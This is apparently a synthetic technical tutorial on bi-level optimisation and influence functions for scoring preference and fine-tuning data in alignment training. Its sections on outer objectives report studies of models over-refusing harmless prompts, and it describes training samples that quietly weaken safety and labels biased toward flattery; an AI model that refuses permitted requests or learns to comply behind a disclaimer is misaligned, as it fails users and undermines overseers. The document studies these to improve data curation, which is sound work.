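# Bi-level optimisation for scoring and prioritising alignment training data

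## Preference data, fine-tuning and the effect of one sample

Bi-level optimisation means solving one optimisation problem that has another nested inside it. Researchers who train language models use it to estimate whether each sample in a training dataset moves the model towards the behaviour they want, has no effect, or does harm. They can then use these estimates to clean the dataset before training or to give some samples more weight than others.

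A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue text. A later phase, post-training, teaches it to answer questions well and turn down dangerous requests. According to *WildTrace* (2026), post-training now typically combines supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly published models, describes a post-training run that uses all three.

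### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts that each come with one good response. Training raises the probability that the model gives to that response, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it.

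SFT can only teach a model to imitate, and many prompts have no single best answer to imitate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using comparisons on open-ended writing, and the model's developers built over 100,000 of them. A comparison is usually a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). The annotator who chooses may be a person or another model.

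The older way to learn from pairs is to train a reward model, a separate network that maps a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to one number, $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT.

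Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution: the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

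$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward margin. Write $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of a response's probability. The margin is then

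$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$, where the margin $m_\theta$ measures how far training has shifted the model from its starting point towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs.

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by $e^2$ and that of the rejected one by $e^{-1}$. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$ and the loss has fallen to about 0.55. If the annotator had labelled the same pair the other way round, the margin would be $-0.3$ and the loss about 0.85.

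### The gradient and the Hessian

Training lowers the loss using its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, which is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves all the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. Each sample has its own gradient, which determines how a training step on that sample alone would change the current model.

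For a preference pair under DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-m_\theta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor in front, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, scales the pair's gradient. With a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, because the model already ranks the two responses as the label does. With a margin of $-3$ it is about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found this factor important, since a naive version without it could make the model degenerate. But if the label is wrong and the model ranks the responses correctly, the margin is negative, so the pair gets a large weight and moves the model in the wrong direction.

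The Hessian, $H = \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its entries show how each part of the gradient changes as each parameter moves, which describes the curvature of the loss surface. A push of a given size on the parameters shifts the trained model a long way where the surface is flat and hardly at all where it curves sharply. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient has 7 billion entries and the Hessian has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$, more than any computer can store.

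### What one sample is worth

The quantity everyone would like to have is the leave-one-out effect. Train a model on the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$, train another on the same dataset without the sample $d$, and compare the two. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*,

$$\text{LOO}(d) = v(\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) - v(\theta_{\mathcal{D} \setminus \{d\}}),$$

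where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the parameters that training on $\mathcal{D}$ produces and $v$ measures the resulting model on held-out data. If higher values of $v$ mean better alignment, a positive effect means that the sample helped. The idea is older than language models: *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces it to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982 on deleting single cases from statistical data.

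Measuring the effect of every sample in a dataset of $N$ samples takes $N+1$ training runs, one with the full dataset and one with each sample left out. The experiments in *GAW-PO* (2026), a method for weighting tokens in preference training, used about 209,000 preference pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model, and one full training run took about 40 GPU-hours. Leaving out each pair in turn would therefore take about 8.4 million GPU-hours, or nearly a year on 1,000 GPUs, whereas training once on the full dataset would take about four hours on ten GPUs.

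Even that estimate is too low, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data in a different order produce slightly different models, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one sample among 209,000. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. According to the survey, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

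Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the effect of removing one sample at a scale small enough for repeated retraining, using GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, and a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. They chose 50 sequences to remove one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one sequence missing from each, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, they kept the order and grouping of the remaining samples identical, so that only the missing sequence differed. Covering all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

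In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is further training that lowers the probability a model gives to chosen texts. They found that unlearning one sample barely changed the model's parameters, so they used groups of 32 samples to get a detectable effect. Unlearning some groups improved alignment and unlearning others damaged it, although every sample was an example of bad output.

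### Why samples differ

Suppose an annotator compares two responses to a prompt asking whether it is safe to give a dog ibuprofen for a sore leg. One response warns that the drug can poison dogs and suggests calling a vet, and the other recommends half a tablet twice a day. The annotator means to pick the warning but clicks on the wrong box. DPO then trains the model to recommend the tablet, because it treats the mistaken label the same as a careful judgment. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RE-PO* that all methods that treat labels as certain have this weakness.

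Wrong labels are common, but their exact rate is hard to establish. Cao and colleagues report that often between 20% and 40% of pairs are corrupted or inconsistent. That range comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, who collected it from earlier work, including a rate of 19–37% for crowd workers on one benchmark. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked four widely used open datasets with an independent reward model, whose preference matched the recorded choice on only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's errors, since Gao and colleagues list error rates of 21% to 37% for such models. In other pairs the two responses are nearly the same, and there may be no right label.

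The harm a wrong label does depends on how many other labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on labels they had corrupted at controlled rates, then measured its win rate against the model before DPO. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, corrupting another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by under 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model was small by present standards, but the pattern makes sense because correct labels outweigh a few wrong ones, while near an even split each label has more influence on which preference the model learns.

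A redundant pair is harmless but not worth the computing time. Suppose a dataset contains forty rewordings of a question about the capital of Australia, each with "Canberra" chosen and "Sydney" rejected. Removing any one of them has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, because the other thirty-nine still train the model to prefer "Canberra", but removing all forty may well cause the model to go back to "Sydney". The survey reports that a coherent group of samples often has more influence than the sum of its members' separate influences. Redundancy also occurs in real data. Djuhera and colleagues found substantial overlap between TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, which developers often combine.

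The third example comes from ordinary SFT data. A bank fine-tunes a model on 20,000 customer-service dialogues. In one of them, a customer asks how to open an account in a dead relative's name, and the reply is polite, complete and clearly written. The sample is good customer service, but it also teaches the model to help with fraud. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict in terms of losses: fitting some task samples better makes the model fit safe responses worse.

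Li and colleagues found a real case in the SFT data of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The prompt asks for a hateful monologue and presents it as neutral documentation of a fictional future. The response contains reasoning about safety and a disclaimer, followed by the monologue. Two gradient-based methods independently ranked this sample as the most influential for many dissimilar test prompts, including a legal question about negligence and a request to write about the effects of verbal abuse. A search by text similarity missed it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. This is plausible, but they did not check it by retraining the model without the sample.

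A careful reader would probably have flagged that monologue. Many harmful samples are harder to spot, since data that weakens a model's safety often looks benign, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stresses. A sample also has no fixed value. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a pair which benefits one model may harm another. Any useful estimate therefore has to take into account the particular model and its training.

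### Two levels and what they are for

Bi-level optimisation treats training as a step inside a larger problem. Each sample in the candidate pool, the dataset under examination, gets a weight that sets how much it counts in training. The inner problem is to find the parameters that best fit the weighted data. The outer objective measures how good the trained model is, usually by its performance on a small trusted set of good examples. Changing a weight changes the trained model and therefore its score. The aim is to work out how the score would change without retraining the model each time. Influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients, are the best-known tool for this.

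Researchers use these methods in three ways. One is scoring, which gives each sample a number, the estimated change in the outer objective if that sample were given slightly more weight and everything else stayed the same. These scores are all an auditor needs to decide which samples to read first.

Selecting a subset is harder, because the value of a sample depends on what else is in the subset. The usual shortcut is to score every sample and keep the highest-scoring ones, but this can fail with the forty Canberra pairs. Their exact leave-one-out scores would all be near zero, so the cut could remove every one. According to the survey, most estimated scores give similar samples similar importance, so the cut may instead keep all forty when two or three would be enough.

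Learning weights allows a sample to count partially instead of being either kept or dropped. A doubtful pair might count 0.3 times as much as a sound one. The weights are adjusted together, so each can depend on the others. Weighting does not require two levels. Cao and colleagues weight each pair by the estimated probability that its label is correct, with no outer objective, so a correctly labelled pair that damages safety keeps its full weight. Feng and colleagues use two levels and drop samples whose weight is zero, so one calculation both selects and weights the data. Shen and colleagues learn a weight for every sample in a fine-tuning dataset, keep a fixed percentage of the samples with the highest weights, and then fine-tune on those samples without the weights.

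## Posing the problem in two levels

Number the samples in the candidate pool from 1 to $N$, and write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the training loss on sample $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. Let $F(\theta)$ be the outer objective, with lower values meaning better alignment. The general problem is then

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; F(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

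The condition on the right is the inner problem. "Arg min" means the parameters that make the sum as small as possible, so $\theta^*(w)$ is the model that training produces when the samples have weights $w$. The outer problem, on the left, is to find the weights in the permitted set $\mathcal{W}$ whose trained model does best on $F$. Evaluating $F$ exactly for a single choice of weights takes a full training run.

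The inner problem is usually SFT or DPO, but it does not have to fit the samples. Feng and colleagues use the inner problem for unlearning, where $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of a bad text and an extra term $\lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ keeps the parameters near their starting values $\theta_0$.

With large models, the inner problem often has many solutions that fit the pool equally well but differ on $F$. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, use the outer problem to select the solution that does best on $F$, whereas Shen and colleagues write the problem as if there were only one solution. This difference matters when comparing selection with simpler methods.

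The two-level form was used well before language models. In hyperparameter optimisation, the outer variable is a training setting, such as the strength of a penalty, and the outer objective is the loss on held-out data. Pedregosa published a gradient method for this in 2016, and Franceschi and colleagues published others in 2017. The same approach can be used to judge data if the training setting is replaced with one weight per sample. Ren and colleagues did this in 2018 for images with noisy labels, using a small set of clean labels as the trusted set. Borsos and colleagues used two levels to find coresets, which are small subsets that train a model nearly as well as the full dataset, and Feng and colleagues draw on that work. For language models, Pan and colleagues learned a weight for each data source in 2024, while Shen and colleagues concurrently learned one for each sample.

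### Choosing the outer objective

Shen and colleagues set $F$ to the average SFT loss per token on a trusted set of prompts with safe responses. A company that has already trained a model to be safe will have such a set. The weakness of this $F$ is that it doesn't measure anything outside the set. If every trusted example is a refusal of a dangerous request, a model that also refuses to explain how to kill a Python process scores just as well as one that answers. A pool sample with a helpful answer to that question could even lose weight if training on it makes refusals slightly less probable.

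The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from experiments that changed the training mix without using two-level methods. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts after training on hard adversarial prompts alone. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts, worded to look like attacks, reduced this to 14–17%, but the share of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for three models fine-tuned on school mathematics with varying amounts of safety data mixed in. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. A refusal-only outer objective should also increase refusals of harmless requests, though probably by less, because the weights can only favour refusals already in the pool.

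Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the trusted set can reduce over-refusal, but the effect depends on how the prompts are worded. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training on refusals together with Alpaca, a generic instruction dataset, still produced strong over-refusal. Harmless prompts built from the innocent parts of harmful prompts gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal. The form of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safety responses into the refusal itself and the reasons for it, and found that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely compromised safety.

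Held-out preference pairs are a broader test because they can cover helpfulness and style as well as safety. The outer objective is then the DPO loss on these pairs, which the inner problem does not train on. This loss depends on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. It also reflects the annotators' mistakes and tastes.

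Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs against 3,000 held-out ones, using two models of about a billion parameters or less. They split the scored pairs into thirds by score, continued DPO on each third separately, and evaluated the resulting models on 300 further pairs. The middle third gave steady improvement. With the highest-scoring third, which should have been the best training data, the loss first fell and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since preferences are subjective and a held-out sample represents them imperfectly.

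The average DPO loss and the average margin can rise together because the loss flattens out at large margins. If ten pairs each have a margin of 0.3, their average loss is 0.55. If two of the margins then grow to 5 and the other eight fall to $-0.2$, the average margin rises to 0.84 and the average loss rises to 0.64. The model now ranks eight of the ten pairs wrongly, but an outer objective built on the average margin would show an improvement.

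A reward model can score responses that the trained model writes itself, so $F$ does not depend on a fixed list of answers. Feng and colleagues set $F$ to minus the expected reward. They leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model because the $\lambda$ term in their inner problem has a similar effect. The main danger is that the weights come to favour whatever the reward model scores too highly. Reward also leaves out qualities it was not built to measure. With one version of their method, the average reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from $-5.0$ to 1.1, while its perplexity rose from 3.9 to 9.4. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and Feng and colleagues take low values as a sign of fluency. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 6% to 21%, so the text had not become gibberish, but nothing in $F$ would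 have prevented it from doing so.

A fourth objective uses earlier versions of the model as the standard. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, wanted to repair models whose safety had suffered in fine-tuning. They had the original safe model $\pi_0$ and the task-tuned model $\pi_{\text{task}}$, and asked for a model that behaves like the original on harmful prompts and like the tuned one on task prompts:

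$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{task}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. This objective needs no new labels, and unlike a safety loss alone, it protects the skill that the fine-tuning was for. But it treats the original model's faults as correct. One of the models that Zhang, He and colleagues repaired had complied with 23.6% of harmful test requests before any fine-tuning, and a perfect score on the first term would restore that behaviour. The sum also omits harmless questions that sound dangerous, unless the task prompts include them. This is a concern here because all 256 candidate samples pair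 a harmful request with a refusal.

### Choosing which weights to permit

If the weights only had to be non-negative, they could all be set to zero. The inner sum would then be zero for every $\theta$, so every model would solve the inner problem, and the outer problem could select the one with the lowest $F$. This is the same as training on the trusted set alone, and it gives no information about the pool. Methods that solve both levels together by penalties are especially prone to this, because they add the weighted training loss to $F$ and can reduce that loss by shrinking the weights.

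Fixing the sum of the weights closes this loophole. The general problem loses no generality, since doubling every weight doesn't change the inner solution. Unlearning is different because of the extra $\lambda$ term. With zero weights the model stays at $\theta_0$, a sensible baseline, and doubling the weights makes the unlearning stronger.

Shen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues fix the sum with a softmax. Each sample gets a free number $\omega_i$, positive or negative, and its weight is

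$$w_i = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\omega_j}}.$$

The weights are always positive and sum to one, so ordinary gradient steps on $\omega$ keep them in the permitted set. Raising one weight lowers all the others. No weight reaches exactly zero at any finite $\omega_i$, so anyone who wants a smaller dataset has to remove examples afterwards, as Shen and colleagues do. Their final training run ignores the weights, so it differs from the run that the outer problem optimised.

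A binary choice avoids that mismatch. Zhang, He and colleagues require each $w_i$ to be 0 or 1 and exactly $m$ of them to be 1, so the inner problem is ordinary training on $m$ samples. However, the number of possible selections can grow quickly with $m$. There are 256 ways to choose one sample from 256, but about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose ten. Gradients also do not apply directly to binary weights, so the usual approach is to allow fractional weights during the search.

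Zhang, He and colleagues also include a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ in their outer objective, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. When the weights are binary and exactly $m$ samples are selected, the penalty is always $\lambda m$, so it doesn't affect which samples are chosen. They expect it to encourage sparse selections when the weights can be fractions. If the total weight is fixed, however, it seems to do the opposite, because the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal.

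Feng and colleagues restrict the weights to a simplex, so they are non-negative and add up to one, and some can be exactly zero. To keep the selection small, they add a penalty proportional to $\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}$. Putting all the weight on one sample makes this sum 1, while spreading it evenly over 100 samples makes it $100 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 10$. The more familiar penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, would have no effect because it always equals one on a simplex.

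The square-root penalty is concave, not strictly convex as Feng and colleagues describe it. Because it is concave, it favours a few large weights over many small ones, and the search can settle on a set of samples that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The penalty's slope is also infinite at zero, so no excluded sample would ever look worth adding if judged by the slope of the full objective. A working algorithm therefore needs another way to decide which samples to add.

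### Why not mix in the trusted data?

Anyone with a trusted set could skip the outer problem and add the set directly to the training data. This direct mixing takes little compute and often works well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a result by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, this is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Direct mixing may be enough if the pool is sound and only lacks safety examples.

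Mixing runs into difficulty when some of the pool contradicts the trusted set. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and a pool of two samples, with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. The first pulls $\theta$ towards 1 and the second towards $-1$. The trusted loss is $(\theta-1)^2$, so the right answer is 1. Direct mixing gives the pool a share $\rho$ of the total and the trusted set the rest, and minimises

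$$\rho \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\theta-1)^2 + (\theta+1)^2\big] + (1-\rho)(\theta-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = 1-\rho$. With equal shares, $\theta = 0.5$ and the trusted loss is 0.25.

If the two samples instead have weights $w$ and $1-w$, the inner solution is $\theta = 2w-1$ and the trusted loss is $4(1-w)^2$. This loss is lowest at $w=1$, so solving the outer problem drops the second sample, and training reaches $\theta = 1$ with a trusted loss of zero. Mixing approaches that result only as $\rho$ goes to zero, which removes the influence of the good sample as well as the bad one. That does no harm in this example because the trusted loss already covers the information in the good sample, but in real fine-tuning the pool is there to supply information that the trusted set lacks.

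Xiao and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. Their main assumption is separability: some single model has zero loss on every sample in the pool. They also assume that no such model is optimal on the trusted set, and that at least one sample is useful, meaning that some model which is optimal on the trusted set fits that sample perfectly. Two gaps measure how far the pool and the trusted set conflict. $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ is the lowest average pool loss among models that are optimal on the trusted set. $\Delta_{\text{sft}}$ is the lowest excess trusted loss among models that fit the whole pool. The theorem states that the two-level solution has a strictly lower trusted loss than direct mixing whenever the pool's share $\rho$ exceeds

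$$\rho_c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sft}}}{\Delta_{\text{val}} + \Delta_{\text{sft}}}.$$

With $\Delta_{\text{sft}} = 0.2$ and $\Delta_{\text{val}} = 0.6$, for instance, the threshold is 0.25.

The proof starts by putting all the weight on a useful sample. Every model that fits this sample perfectly then solves the inner problem, including one that is optimal on the trusted set, so the two-level solution reaches the lowest possible trusted loss, $v_*$. If mixing also reached $v_*$, its mixed loss would be at least $\rho\Delta_{\text{val}} + (1-\rho)v_*$. But the best model that fits the whole pool has a mixed loss of $(1-\rho)(v_* + \Delta_{\text{sft}})$, which is lower whenever $\rho > \rho_c$. Since mixing minimises the mixed loss, it cannot reach $v_*$ in that case.

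The one-parameter example does not meet the separability assumption, because $\theta$ cannot be both 1 and $-1$. A second parameter fixes this. Let the pool losses be $(a-1)^2$ and $(b+1)^2$, and the trusted loss $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$. The model $a=1$, $b=-1$ now fits the whole pool, and the gaps are $\Delta_{\text{val}} = 2$ and $\Delta_{\text{sft}} = 4$, so the threshold is two thirds. Exceeding this threshold is sufficient for selection to outperform mixing, but not necessary. Selection already does better at $\rho = 0.5$, where mixing gives $b = 1/3$ and a trusted loss of about 0.44.

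The theorem's guarantee covers the model that the outer problem picks, but it may not hold for a model trained afterwards on the selected data. In the same example, the two-level solution puts all the weight on the first sample, which fixes $a$ at 1 and leaves $b$ free, and the outer problem then sets $b$ to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on that sample alone would leave $b$ unchanged. If $b$ started at 0, the trusted loss would end up at 1, which is worse than mixing. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from a model that is already safety-aligned, which corresponds to starting with $b$ near 1.

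Separability also makes the size of a positive weight irrelevant to the inner solution. If every weight is positive, the weighted loss is zero only for models that fit every sample, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 0.9, and only a weight of exactly zero changes the solution. A softmax reaches zero only when $\omega_i$ goes to minus infinity, which Xiao and colleagues allow in their definitions. Real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, and in their experiments an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still had a loss of about 0.9 on the pool data. Partial weights can therefore matter in practice, but the theorem does not explain how.

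In those experiments, two-level training gave a modest gain. The trusted set was the instruction dataset OpenOrca, and the pool was a cleaned version of Alpaca. The Llama model's loss on held-out OpenOrca examples was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for equal mixing and 0.92 for training on the pool alone. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.38, 1.41 and 1.56. The differences from equal mixing are larger than the variation across four runs, and two-level training took about 12% more computing time for the Llama model. But Xiao and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio that included trusted data. Mixing with a smaller share for the pool might have matched two-level training, and they claim an advantage only over mixing with a ratio that has not been properly tuned.

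## Deriving the score of a single sample

Evaluating $F$ for new weights takes a full training run, but computing how fast $F$ initially changes as one sample's weight increases takes no further training. This rate is the sample's influence score, and we find it by differentiating the condition that a trained model satisfies.

### From one weight to the outer objective

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the weighted loss. Some inner problems also contain a term that does not depend on the weights, such as the $\lambda$ term in unlearning. Call it $R(\theta)$, with $R = 0$ for ordinary SFT or DPO. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

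$$\sum_{j} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) + \nabla R(\theta^*) = 0.$$

This optimality condition holds for every choice of weights, which means that its left side stays at zero as $w_i$ changes. The weight $w_i$ affects the left side in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of sample $i$ directly, and it moves $\theta^*$, which changes all the other gradients. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ therefore gives two terms:

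$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) + H\, \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta^*) + \nabla^2 R(\theta^*).$$

Solving for the response of the parameters gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The sample pushes the model down its own gradient, and the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a movement, which is small where the loss curves sharply. The last step is the chain rule, which multiplies this movement by the slope of the outer objective:

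$$s_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla F(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Mathematicians call the method implicit differentiation, because it differentiates the equation that defines $\theta^*$ without needing a formula for $\theta^*$. The list of all $N$ scores is the hypergradient. The product $H^{-1}\nabla F$ is the same for every sample, so it needs computing only once. Each score then takes one dot product with that sample's gradient.

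Lower $F$ means better alignment, so a helpful sample has a negative score. If the outer objective is maximised, as with a reward $J$, the same formula with $J$ in place of $F$ gives helpful samples positive scores. Papers use different sign conventions, so the convention is the first thing to check when comparing them.

The formula is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought from robust statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They give each of $n$ samples a weight of $1/n$, add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one of them, and take the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. Removing the sample corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is the score times $-1/n$. In a pool of 10,000 samples, removing one with a score of $-2$ should raise $F$ by about 0.0002.

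### Conditions on the trained model

The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Fine-tuning a language model usually satisfies neither condition, because developers stop early and some directions in parameter space have zero or negative curvature. Koh and Liang handle this by adding a damping term $\lambda I$ to the Hessian, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has the same effect as penalising large parameter changes. They tested this on an image classifier that had not converged, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential samples. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters because the classifier had only 2,616.

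A perfect fit causes a different problem. If the model has zero loss on every sample in the pool, then every $\nabla \ell_i$ is zero and, with damping, so is every score. This matches the earlier finding that the size of a positive weight makes no difference under separability.

Scores from ordinary training are also relative to the rest of the pool. With $R=0$, the optimality condition forces the weighted scores to cancel:

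$$\sum_i w_i s_i = -\nabla F^\top H^{-1} \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i = 0.$$

Unless all the scores are zero, some samples will have the harmful sign even in an excellent dataset. The sign shows only whether $F$ would improve if a little weight moved from the rest of the pool to that sample. Deleting every sample with the harmful sign would therefore remove part of almost any dataset, however clean.

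### The score of a preference pair

Now let both levels use the DPO loss, with $V$ held-out pairs defining $F$. Write $\Delta g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the chosen-minus-rejected gradient of pair $i$. The gradient of its loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta g_i$, where $m_i$ is its margin. Putting this into the general formula for both the training pair and the held-out pairs gives

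$$s_i = -\beta^2\, \sigma(-m_i) \Big[\frac{1}{V} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \sigma(-m_j)\, \Delta g_j\Big]^\top H^{-1} \Delta g_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues use this formula with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix and the sign reversed, so that positive scores are helpful.

The difference $\Delta g_i$ is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. If both responses open with the same sentence, the gradients for that sentence cancel exactly, and only the text after the first difference contributes. The bracket is the average of the corresponding directions for the held-out pairs. After the adjustment for curvature, a training pair gets a helpful score if its direction aligns with this average and a harmful score if it opposes it.

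The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, which also appears in the DPO gradient, is the probability of the opposite label under the model's implicit rewards, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. A pair's score therefore changes during training, and a pair that was very useful early on can have a score near zero by the end. Zhang and colleagues still count such well-learned pairs as good data.

The factor $\beta^2$ is the same for every pair, so it does not affect the ranking, although $\beta$ also enters through the margins.

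The effect of $H^{-1}$ is easiest to see in a simpler model. Koh and Liang derived the score for logistic regression, where it has the same two $\sigma$ factors but uses input features in place of $\Delta g$. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When $H^{-1}$ was included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training samples resist a change in the parameters, which a plain dot product leaves out.

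The formula also gives the effect of correcting a label. Koh and Liang show that replacing one version of a sample with another changes the parameters in proportion to the difference between the two gradients. For a preference pair, swapping the labels changes the gradient from $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta g_i$ to $+\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,\Delta g_i$. Since $\sigma(m_i) + \sigma(-m_i) = 1$, the difference is $\beta\,\Delta g_i$ for any margin. A well-learned pair can therefore have a score near zero, meaning that deleting it would have little effect, even though reversing its label would do real damage.

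Label errors in the held-out pairs have a disproportionate effect, because the bracket weights each pair by $\sigma(-m_j)$. Suppose the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, with a margin of 3 on correctly labelled pairs and $-3$ on mislabelled ones. Each mislabelled pair then counts 20 times as much as a correctly labelled one. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled pairs have as much total weight in the average as the correctly labelled ones. This may partly explain why training on the highest-scoring third of the pairs led to overfitting in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

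*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same derivation works for a separate reward model, with the margin becoming the difference between the two rewards. Min, Lee and colleagues stress that the held-out set determines what the score measures. A training pair can look harmful when scored against one set and harmless when scored against another. They used 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short to find labels biased towards long answers, and 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective to find labels that favoured flattery.

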